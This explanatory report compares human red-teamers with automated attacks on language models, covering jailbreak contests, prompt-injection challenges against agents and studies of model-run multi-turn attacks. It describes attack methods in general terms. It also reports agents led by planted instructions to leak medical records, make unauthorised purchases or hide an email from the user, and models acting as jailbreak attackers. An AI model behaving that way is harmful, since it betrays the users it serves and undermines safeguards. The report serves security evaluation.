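# Will human red-teamers keep an edge over machine-generated attacks on AI models?

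## What human and automated red-teaming are, and what an edge would mean

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find weaknesses to fix or measure. The practice came to AI from computer security. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that when the company began red-teaming in mid-2022, there was a large literature on red-teaming software but few standards for language models, the programs behind chatbots. People did most of the early work, but language models now do a growing share. A developer deciding how many human red-teamers to keep paying needs to know whether they still find weaknesses that the models miss.

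Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant built on a language model and forbids it to reveal how any novel ends. If a customer asks outright, the assistant refuses. If she asks as part of a game and the assistant reveals the ending, her input is a jailbreak, an attack that makes a model give help its rules forbid. If the same game works for nearly every novel in the shop with only the title changed, it is a universal jailbreak.

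In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in material that the assistant reads on a user's behalf. Suppose the assistant reads customers' reviews before it recommends a book, and someone posts a review telling it to recommend one title to everybody. The assistant could then encounter the attack while answering a customer's ordinary request for advice. The danger is greater with AI agents, which read web pages and email and can also act, for instance by sending messages or changing files.

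The bookshop could add a safety classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, uses such classifiers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some kinds of AI development, and the system refuses the request or hands it to a less capable model. An attack on such a system must get past the classifier as well as the model.

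### The first experiments

Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for most later work. The earlier one, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022), used one language model to attack another. The attacker model wrote questions, the target model (a chatbot with 280 billion parameters) answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. With a one-line prompt and no training, the attacker produced half a million questions, of which 3.7% drew an offensive reply. The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the target's reply was offensive. This raised the success rate above 40%, but the questions became much less varied. 78% of them contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

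In the same paper, Perez and colleagues made an early comparison with human attackers, using 2,598 questions that paid adversaries had written for an older dataset. A more gently trained attacker model matched those questions in both difficulty and variety. But about 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for the trained attackers. The researchers took this as a sign that people and machines were finding different failures.

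Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reported on 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Each worker talked with an assistant, picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. About 50 people produced some 80% of the attacks, and some workers were reliably better than others at drawing out harmful replies. Pay by the task led some workers to fill in the same template over and over. More tellingly, when the researchers informally tried the models themselves, they found a class of role-play attacks that was missing from the crowdworker dataset they released.

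### Four things that go by the name "automated"

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) counts testing as automated if it uses "AI models or templating" to generate inputs. This common usage groups very different attackers together.

The simplest form of automated red-teaming is a script that a person writes. It might translate every request into another language, encode it, or place it in the same fictional story. This is human red-teaming in bulk, because a person thought of the attack and the computer only repeats it.

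In string search, an algorithm alters a piece of text over many steps and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. The results often look arbitrary or unintelligible, as Perez and colleagues observed of earlier work. The algorithm produces the final string without a person writing it, but it usually doesn't produce a strategy, meaning a category of attack that someone could describe and reuse.

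A language model prompted to attack can produce strategies as well as wordings. Its attacks are adaptive, meaning that it reads the target's refusal, revises the request and tries again. On current models, such attacks work much better than scripts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack over 7,826 harmful requests. It found that fixed obfuscation was almost fully neutralised, while the strongest adaptive search broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests, so testing only with scripts would have made the model look nearly safe.

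The last kind is a model that developers have trained to attack, or set up as an agent with a plan, a memory and tools. The attacker that fixed on "invisible" was a primitive example. Anthropic describes a loop in which a model generates attacks, the developer retrains the target to withstand them, and the cycle repeats. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the attacker earns an extra reward for attacks that differ from its past attempts, and another model generates the goals. Scripts reuse attacks that people devised earlier. Only prompted models and this last kind generate attacks in the full sense, so whether people keep an edge depends on how they compare with those two.

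### What a success rate counts

Nearly all comparisons rest on the attack success rate, a term with two meanings. It can be the share of attempts that work, which is how *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) defines it, or the share of forbidden questions or test scenarios on which an attack works, as in *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The two rates can differ enormously. In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. Yet on a subset of the attacks that the organisers selected, a single query was enough to make models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. For Claude Opus 4.5 working in a browser with its newer safeguards, Anthropic gives a success rate of 1.4%. This is a share of attacks,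 and because the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded can be much higher.

The link between the two measures is a short piece of probability. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

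1 − (1 − p)^k.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The table compares an attacker with that success rate (p = 0.5%) to one whose attempts succeed four times as often.

| Independent tries | Success per try 0.5% | Success per try 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 18.3% |
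| 100 | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

The better attacker scores higher in every row. But if it gets one try and the worse attacker gets a hundred, the better one scores 2% and the worse one 39%.

Published work contains real cases of this. Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies only a model's sampling settings, reportedly succeeded 89% of the time on one model, against 31% for string search. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first figure took the best of 392 responses for each request, while the second used a single response. The same paper reports sending unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies vary a lot. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that the best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored on that model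 under a slightly different judge.

Even when two attackers have equal budgets, which one does better can depend on the budget's size. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simple random alterations of a request did worse than a trained attacker against GPT-4.1-mini on one try, but better by the fifteenth. The result can also depend on whether the budget is measured in tries, hours or dollars. A try that takes a person several minutes may cost a fraction of a cent when a program makes it, so comparisons at equal numbers of tries will tend to favor people, and comparisons at equal spending will tend to favor programs.

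The formula is also an idealisation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a security firm's test in which strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each try had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some targets are harder than others. If half the scenarios fell to 9.4% of tries and the other half never fell, the average would still be 4.7%, but the success rate could never exceed 50%, however many tries were made. VentureBeat reports a similar split for Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while on a graphical interface without added safeguards the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th. Feng and colleagues allow for this variation by giving each request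 its own success probability. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks as a power of the number of tries, much more slowly than the simple formula implies. From 100 tries per request, they could predict the success rate at 1,000 to within about two percentage points on average.

Tries may also not be independent. Sending the same text repeatedly to a model that always gives the same reply counts as only one try. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses as a check. An adaptive attacker's tries are dependent in a different way, because each builds on the last. In the same study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, about half of one adaptive search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, and later steps added fewer and fewer.

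Some attackers need to succeed more than once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes counting a request as broken only if all k tries succeed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of this is p^k, which falls as k grows. An attack that works half the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has only about a one in a thousand chance of succeeding in all ten.

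### Who decides that an attack worked

Each of these rates depends on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Wan and colleagues gave the same 1,040 responses to eight commonly used automated judges and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap for an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% with a judge that only checks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a model that rates whether the answer is specific and convincing. Of the 50 responses they examined, 31 only translated the request back into English.

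These errors matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are against the best-defended models. Suppose the real success rate is 0.5% per try, and the judge recognises every real success but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate is then about 1.5%, and two thirds of the recorded successes are false. If the errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 tries at each scenario appears to break 78% of scenarios, when the true figure is 39%. Human judges are not fully reliable either. When Ganguli and colleagues had several raters score the same attacks, agreement was poor to fair.

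Human and automated attacks can be held to different standards for success. In the contest that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes, people had to make an agent carry out a planted instruction and still finish the user's task. The automated attacks in the same paper only had to make the agent carry out the planted instruction, so the comparison, if anything, understates any lead the people had.

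### What an edge could consist of

Attacks can also be judged on diversity, which is how many different strategies they cover and how evenly, though researchers count strategies in several ways. The attacker that asked about invisibility succeeded very often but scored badly on diversity. A developer who fixed that one weakness would have learned little about the model's other weaknesses. Researchers still mostly measure success. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report a success rate and 11 report diversity.

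A strategy is novel if it was not already known when it was found. Novel strategies are easy to produce if they don't have to work. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that failed. A success rate counts successes with new and old strategies equally, but one new strategy that works can be more useful to a developer than thousands of successes with an old one, because it reveals a weakness that nobody was guarding against.

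An attack transfers when it is found on one model or task and also works on another. Its strategy or its exact wording may transfer, and one can transfer without the other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports strategies that transferred to 21 of 41 behaviours and to several model families. It also reports 95 attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen but not against any closed model.

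Whether humans have an edge also depends on which humans are meant. The best red-teamers are far better than the average one, as the crowdworkers of 2022 already showed, so a program that outdoes the typical participant in a contest may still lose to the winner. A crowd also makes more tries than an individual, and its members have different ideas, so the fair comparison for a thousand people is many runs of an attacking program, preferably of several different programs.

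Finally, an edge can be absolute or comparative. People have an absolute advantage in a task if they do it better than machines. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less other output than machines do by doing it, which is possible even if they are worse at every task. If machines were far better than people at writing variants of an attack but only slightly better at inventing new strategies, people would do best to spend their time on new strategies. The machines' owners would still gain by employing them as long as machine time was scarce and the people's work was worth more than their wages.

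## Public contests and attack platforms

In a red-teaming contest, organisers put models online, publish a list of things the models must not do, and pay people who get the models to do them. Thousands of people have entered such contests since 2024, and later comparisons of human and automated attacks draw much of their human data from these entries. The results depend a good deal on who entered, what earned a prize and which tools the rules allowed.

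### Anthropic's classifier challenges

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two safety classifiers that Anthropic trained on examples generated by a language model from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One screens the user's input, and the other screens the model's answer as it is produced and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic tested a prototype in a closed programme run through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They looked for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten of the same set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions were answered. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that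 of answers from a model without safeguards.

No entrant got the model to answer all ten questions. Entrants filed 113 reports, and nine of these contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best entrant reached six by combining several reports. The researchers' mean estimate of the total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated it with the hours entrants said they had worked, which may have been too high. Anthropic usually gives the effort as over 3,000 hours, which is near the bottom of the researchers' range.

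The prototype was also close to unusable, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Participants earned full payment for half the detail, so they had no financial reason to go further. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grader more than in the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out answers so long that they covered enough of the expected points. One report appeared to succeed completely, but it depended on a bug that let a short stretch of text through after the classifier had flagged it, and testing the classifier alone would have missed that bug.

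Anthropic then built a version whose refusal rate on traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, and tested it with automated attacks first. The researchers combined published jailbreak techniques, attacks their own staff had found and transformations of the text. Of 10,000 such prompts, 86% worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single transformation got answers to all ten chemical-weapons questions in this test.

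People did better in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which anyone could attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, so the count probably leaves out people who tried and failed to pass it.

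Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another entrant's jailbreak borderline universal, because the entrant had to change it for some questions and supply parts of the answer to the last one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000. Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes until the third day, so it's hard to tell whether the late successes came from the money or the accumulated hours.

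Within a week, a crowd found the kind of attack that a test with 10,000 automated prompts had missed. The two tests used different sets of questions, but the larger difference is that the automated prompts followed fixed recipes, while people could study each refusal and try something else. The result is good evidence that people beat scripts, but much weaker evidence about how they would compare with a language model that also adapts.

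Anthropic notes that the public challenge was also easier than a real attack. An automated grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in a real deployment it could have watched for users who kept triggering them and patched the weakness. Anthropic used human red-teamers again, with HackerOne's support, to test the successor system (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

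### Contests against agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs large public contests on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models across 44 scenarios. The entrants didn't know which model was which. In one scenario, the agent was a clerk in a medical practice with access to the records of 100 patients, and entrants had to make it hand over someone else's records.

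Every model failed at least once on every behaviour the organisers had listed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that entrants succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions when they planted instructions in material the agent read, but in only 5.7% when they attacked it directly. These rates are higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded overall because a session can contain many attempts. The gap between planted instructions and direct attacks was widest for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%.

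The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned automation tools and required entrants to craft every submission by hand. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Of the $171,800 in prizes, $86,000 went to the entrants who broke the most combinations of model and behaviour, with speed as the tie-breaker. Another $45,000 was divided among all successful breaks, and $25,800 was for being the first to break a given model on all of a week's behaviours.

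None of this money was for inventing a new kind of attack, so someone who found a template that worked widely did best to apply it quickly to as many targets as possible before looking for another. At least one such template broke Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 58% of the behaviours tested, with only the harmful task changed. The 62,000 successes therefore represent far fewer than 62,000 ideas.

The contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* had fewer participants and a stricter test for success. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 unique attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check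 for urgent email, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about an important deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

Success rates varied widely between models. Entrants succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The rates were higher when counted by scenario, as entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them (35%).

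That last figure is still much lower than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per scenario, so a 0.5% chance per attempt would have broken around 80% of the scenarios. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, and several hundred attempts by a crowd were not enough to break most of them. Entrants also spread their effort unevenly, so some scenarios may have remained unbroken partly because few people tried them.

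Success rates also varied by type of task. Entrants succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that use tools such as shopping or home-automation software, 3.13% on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, and they suspect that these looked more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, contests with artificial scenarios overstate what people could do to a deployed product. This contest also favoured attackers because entrants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, most models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters.

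The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the end of the contest. This could mean that the crowd still had many new ideas, or that people were reusing attacks that worked. For two of the models, the count rose sharply when someone found a template that worked broadly and others could submit more attacks like it. The automated red-teamer in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) has since attacked this contest's scenarios too.

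### The Arena since its relaunch

Gray Swan repeated the prompt injection contest at least five times between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. On 20 October it relaunched the Arena with its largest competition so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, with new scenarios every week until 2 November. Participants attacked agents set up the way companies sell them. Models on the public Arena now run with their safeguards on, but vetted participants sometimes attack models without safeguards in private contests.

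It is now less clear whether entrants may use programs. Before the relaunch, Gray Swan prohibited "automated tools, scripts, or bots" for both generating and submitting jailbreaks. Kahn describes a new rule that a human participant must drive each AI agent being tested, and that anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent will be banned. This seems to permit an entrant to have a language model draft the attack, though Kahn's account doesn't settle the matter. The old ban must have been hard to enforce, since anyone could ask a chatbot for ideas in another window and type them in. Sharma and colleagues mention no such ban in Anthropic's closed programme, where some entrants used other language models to develop their attacks.

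Entrants in the latest contest may also have automated some of their attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a competition from 16 to 27 November 2026 in which success per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Next to that listing, it gives totals of 4,508 red-teamers and 5.7 million messages, with 2.8% of attempts succeeding. These totals probably cover only that contest. If so, the average entrant sent more than 100 messages a day for twelve days. Some people would do that by hand for prize money, but it would be surprising if most did.

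Good human attackers may be getting scarcer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in the first contest, in September 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent now takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to plant material where the agent will find it, and Fredrikson says fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in reporting a shortage, because it sells red-teaming services and needs entrants, but it is also in the best position to observe one.

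### The Crucible study

The Arena's rules long barred programs, but Crucible, a free practice platform from the security company Dreadnode, allowed them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) used Crucible's records to compare manual and automated attacks. Crucible's challenges usually require the attacker to extract a guarded secret from a model. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from a program, and the platform supplies sample code for the latter. The records cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

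In the paper's headline result, users eventually solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with automation and 47.6% of those they attacked manually. The success rate per attempt was only 1.97% overall. The data contain about 6,600 pairs of a user and a challenge they took on, and 347 of these pairs (5.2%) involved automation. The paper sometimes describes the 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but it matches the share of pairs.

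| Approach to a challenge | Pairs of user and challenge | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| Manual and automated sessions | 187 | 63.1% |
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |

The 69.5% figure covers both lower rows. If someone failed with a script and then solved the puzzle by hand, the solve counted as automated.

The users also chose their own approach, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Someone who writes a program to attack a puzzle has already decided to spend time on it and probably knows more than the average visitor, while a visitor who types three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure. The researchers first labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with over 1,000 as automated, then trained a classifier on these clear cases and had language models judge the doubtful ones. This method strengthens the effect because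 it puts nearly everyone who gave up early in the manual group.

Difficulty, by contrast, should lower the automated success rate in the pooled figures because, as Mulla and colleagues point out, people tend to automate when a challenge is hard. Comparing the approaches within each challenge removes much of that problem, and the automated rate was higher on 25 of the 30 challenges. But the counts behind these rates are often tiny, and on one challenge an automated success rate of 50% represents two solves.

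A bigger problem is that automated sessions made far more attempts. The paper gives averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual one. The automated figure can't be right for the whole dataset, because 868 sessions of that length would contain more attempts than the platform recorded in total. If the manual figure is correct, automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. Under the simple formula from the previous section, an attacker who solves 47.6% of challenges would solve about 73% with twice as many tries. The real gain would be smaller because challenges vary in difficulty, but extra tries could still plausibly account for most or all of the automated group's lead, even if its attacks were no better.

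Self-selection also explains much of why manual solves were faster. The median was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. The paper reports that manual solves were 5.2 times faster, although those medians imply nearly eight. As the researchers note, people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so the easy, quick solves are mostly manual. The times also run from a user's first submission to the successful one, so they include any time spent writing code in between.

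The sessions that Mulla and colleagues describe as automated often worked through variations on a theme or tried possibilities by brute force. In their main example, a human chose the theme and a program sent variations on a forbidden database request, succeeding on the 614th try, long after most people would have quit. Some sessions did change their approach in response to the target's replies, and a few may have used a language model to write the attacks, but the labels don't separate these from plain scripts. The study mostly compares people who typed their attacks with people who wrote programs to send them. The researchers recommend that people come up with ideas and programs test the variations. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what tools to give a red-teamer than for deciding whether to employ one, on which it offers little help.

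### How few people produce the results

A small group makes most of the attempts in all of these contests. On Crucible, one user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total, while 41% of users never solved anything. In the prompt injection contest of 464 people, the top 50 made about 88% of the attempts, an average of roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the other participants.

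The top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the successes. If they were largely the same people, their attempts succeeded about as often as anyone else's, and they pulled ahead by making more of them. A program could easily overtake that kind of lead, but a lead in originality may be harder to overtake. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports five templates that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. A developer could probably replace the average entrant with a program and lose very little, but without those four people it might not have learned about their templates.

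Contests are also a cheap way to reach such people. Prizes in the agent contest with almost 2,000 entrants averaged about ten cents per attempt and under three dollars per success. In the prompt injection contest with 464 entrants, they averaged about fifteen cents per attempt and under five dollars per success. The averages are this low because most entrants work for little or nothing. In Anthropic's public challenge, the prizes came to about $15 per hour of effort, and all of the money went to the four winners. Hiring people to do the same work would cost a developer much more, so the result of comparing people and programs at equal spending could depend on whether the comparison used contest prizes or wages.

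When someone wins a contest, we know the target has a weakness that a person can find, but if nobody wins, the target may be strong or the right person may not have entered. We can't learn from either outcome how a program would have done with the same opportunity. Entrants choose their own targets, give up when they like and reuse whatever worked for them before, and the winner is the best of hundreds. For a matched comparison, researchers would have to give people and programs the same targets and judge, and fix in advance how many tries or hours each side gets.

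## Controlled experiments that set people against programs

Four studies since 2024 have given people and programs at least some of the same targets and requests, and a fifth tested only model attackers. The evidence supports only part of an explanation that would cover most of the results, which is that people lead when the automated attack is static or gets only one message, and that their lead shrinks when the program can adapt over many turns of conversation.

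### Programs that get one message

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attacks. The work came mainly from Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming services. The attackers tried to get four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to answer 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Two of the defences, RR and CYGNET, come from the same earlier paper and disrupt the model's internal activity when harmful content appears. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to that activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

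A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window. If the attempt failed, a second red-teamer could start over, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A success counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o accepted it. The table shows the share of requests each side succeeded on.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks together | Best single automated attack |
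|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The headline result is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks broke at single-digit rates. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but not of RR, which people broke on only about half the requests, or DERTA, which the six programs together broke on two thirds. Li and colleagues didn't run the programs on CYGNET themselves, so they took the automated success rates of zero from its developers' paper.

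The main confound is the length of the conversation. All six programs had to succeed with a single message, while people could keep talking for up to half an hour. On HarmBench, 91.6% of people's successes took more than one turn. If only single-turn successes had counted, people would have broken about 6% of requests, averaged over the four defences, compared with about 22% for the six programs together. The 6% figure understates what people could do with one message, since they had no reason to limit themselves to one. Still, the comparison suggests that much of their lead came from being allowed to continue. Crescendo, an automated attack that works over several turns, already existed, but its code wasn't public when Li and colleagues ran their tests.

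Li and colleagues also estimate that human red-teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the programs, which ran at their default settings. In a side experiment, red-teamers and programs tried to get a model to answer 43 biology questions after researchers had tried to make it forget the answers. The red-teamers got answers to 51.2% of the questions, and the six programs together got answers to 25.6%. But the red-teamers had no time limit and spent 240 hours in all, more than five hours per question.

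One red-teamer wrote afterwards that they had relied on a single tactic against DERTA and CYGNET, found that it hardly worked on LAT, and looked for another. CYGNET held up better than RR against automated attacks, but human red-teamers broke it more often. A developer choosing between the two by their automated scores would therefore have picked the one more vulnerable to people.

By October 2025 the gap on one of these defences had reversed. *The Attacker Moves Second* trained a model to attack Circuit Breakers, the method from which RR comes, and broke it on 100% of the HarmBench requests tried. For each request, the attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds, and in each round it proposed an input and saw the reply and a score. Reinforcement learning then improved the attacker. The two papers used different judges and perhaps different sets of requests, so the 100% and the 51.7% aren't strictly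 comparable, but those differences can hardly explain the rise in automated success from single digits. The program did have one advantage over Li's red-teamers, because its score drew on the probabilities that the target assigned to possible words.

### Programs that replay human conversations

A multi-turn automated attack can still be static, with every message fixed in advance. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) took successful conversations from the 537 that Li and colleagues had released and used Google Translate to translate the attacker's messages into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. A program then sent the messages from 55 of the best-translated conversations to seven commercial models, one at a time and in their original order, whatever the model replied. It also sent the English originals.

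For the comparison, native speakers corrected the opening message and then continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages. They had the first five English messages as a guide but could change course depending on the model's replies.

| Language | Replayed by a program | Continued by a person |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
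| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski give overall averages of 59.84% for the program and 75.82% for people (their conclusion has slightly different totals). The program's average is the unweighted mean of its results in the five languages. The same calculation for people gives 72.1%, which makes the gap about 12 points rather than 16.

The targets also differed. The program attacked all seven models, while people attacked only three, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, wasn't among those three. Excluding Haiku would raise the program's English average to about 76% and cut the English gap from 15 points to 12.

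Marx and Dunaiski attribute the human lead mainly to better translation. That may be right for isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the machine translations were worst and often drew irrelevant replies. But the gap was at least as large in English, which needed no translation. Adaptation is the more likely cause there, although people also judged their own sessions, which may have widened the gap. The Kiswahili result comes from a single translator, so it's weak evidence that people had no lead in that language.

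Adapting to the model can't have raised the success rate by much more than the gap between live and replayed attacks. The replayed English conversations succeeded nearly three quarters of the time against models their writers had never attacked. A program could achieve most of what people achieved here by resending what other people had already written.

### Models that run the conversation themselves

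In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025), Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, also at Scale AI, persuaded commercial models to act as attackers with both multiple turns and a memory of their failures. The attacker model planned an approach, held a conversation of two to six turns with the target, and received a judge's report. If it had failed, it planned again using the record of all its earlier failures. It could make up to ten attempts with a strategy of its own choice and ten with each of eight strategies that experienced red-teamers had written, for a maximum of 90 conversations per request.

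Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke GPT-4o on 97.5% of 200 HarmBench requests, which Kritz and colleagues describe as matching expert human red-teamers. Their human baseline followed the earlier Scale AI procedure, with half-hour attempts. Against the better-defended Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best attacking model was OpenAI's o3, which succeeded on 60.5% of requests. The best of the other methods in the comparison scored higher, but many of those methods' scores came from other papers, and one method allowed 100,000 tries per request.

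People had done part of the program's work, which confounds the comparison. A red-teamer wrote the long conversation that persuaded the models to attack, along with general guidance on how to do it. The 97.5% also appears to include successes with the eight human strategies, which helped most against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So the result shows that a model can carry out an expert's plan about as well as the expert, at least on an easy target. It is weaker evidence that the model could have succeeded without the expert. Kritz and colleagues consider comparisons among model attackers more important than comparisons with people.

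Their experiments are more informative about what made the program work. No attacker model produced a useful attack in its first cycle, before it had seen any of the target's replies. In a pilot study, most attackers needed at least six cycles, and more than ten added little. The best conversation length was three turns for Gemini 1.5 Pro and six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In longer conversations, both attackers succeeded less often because they drifted into irrelevant talk.

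Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used a much simpler arrangement. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, each received written instructions and held one ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets for each of 70 requests. The reported overall success rate of 97.14% is the share of requests for which at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target drew the most harmful grade of answer. If the pairings were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 9.4% in each would produce the same total.

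Attackers' success rates, pooled across the nine targets, ranged from 12.9% of requests for Qwen3 235B to 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Success rates against each target, pooled across the four attackers, ranged from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.4%. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave the most harmful grade of answer to more than 4.3% of the requests. The conversations clearly had an effect, but its size depended heavily on both the attacker and the target.

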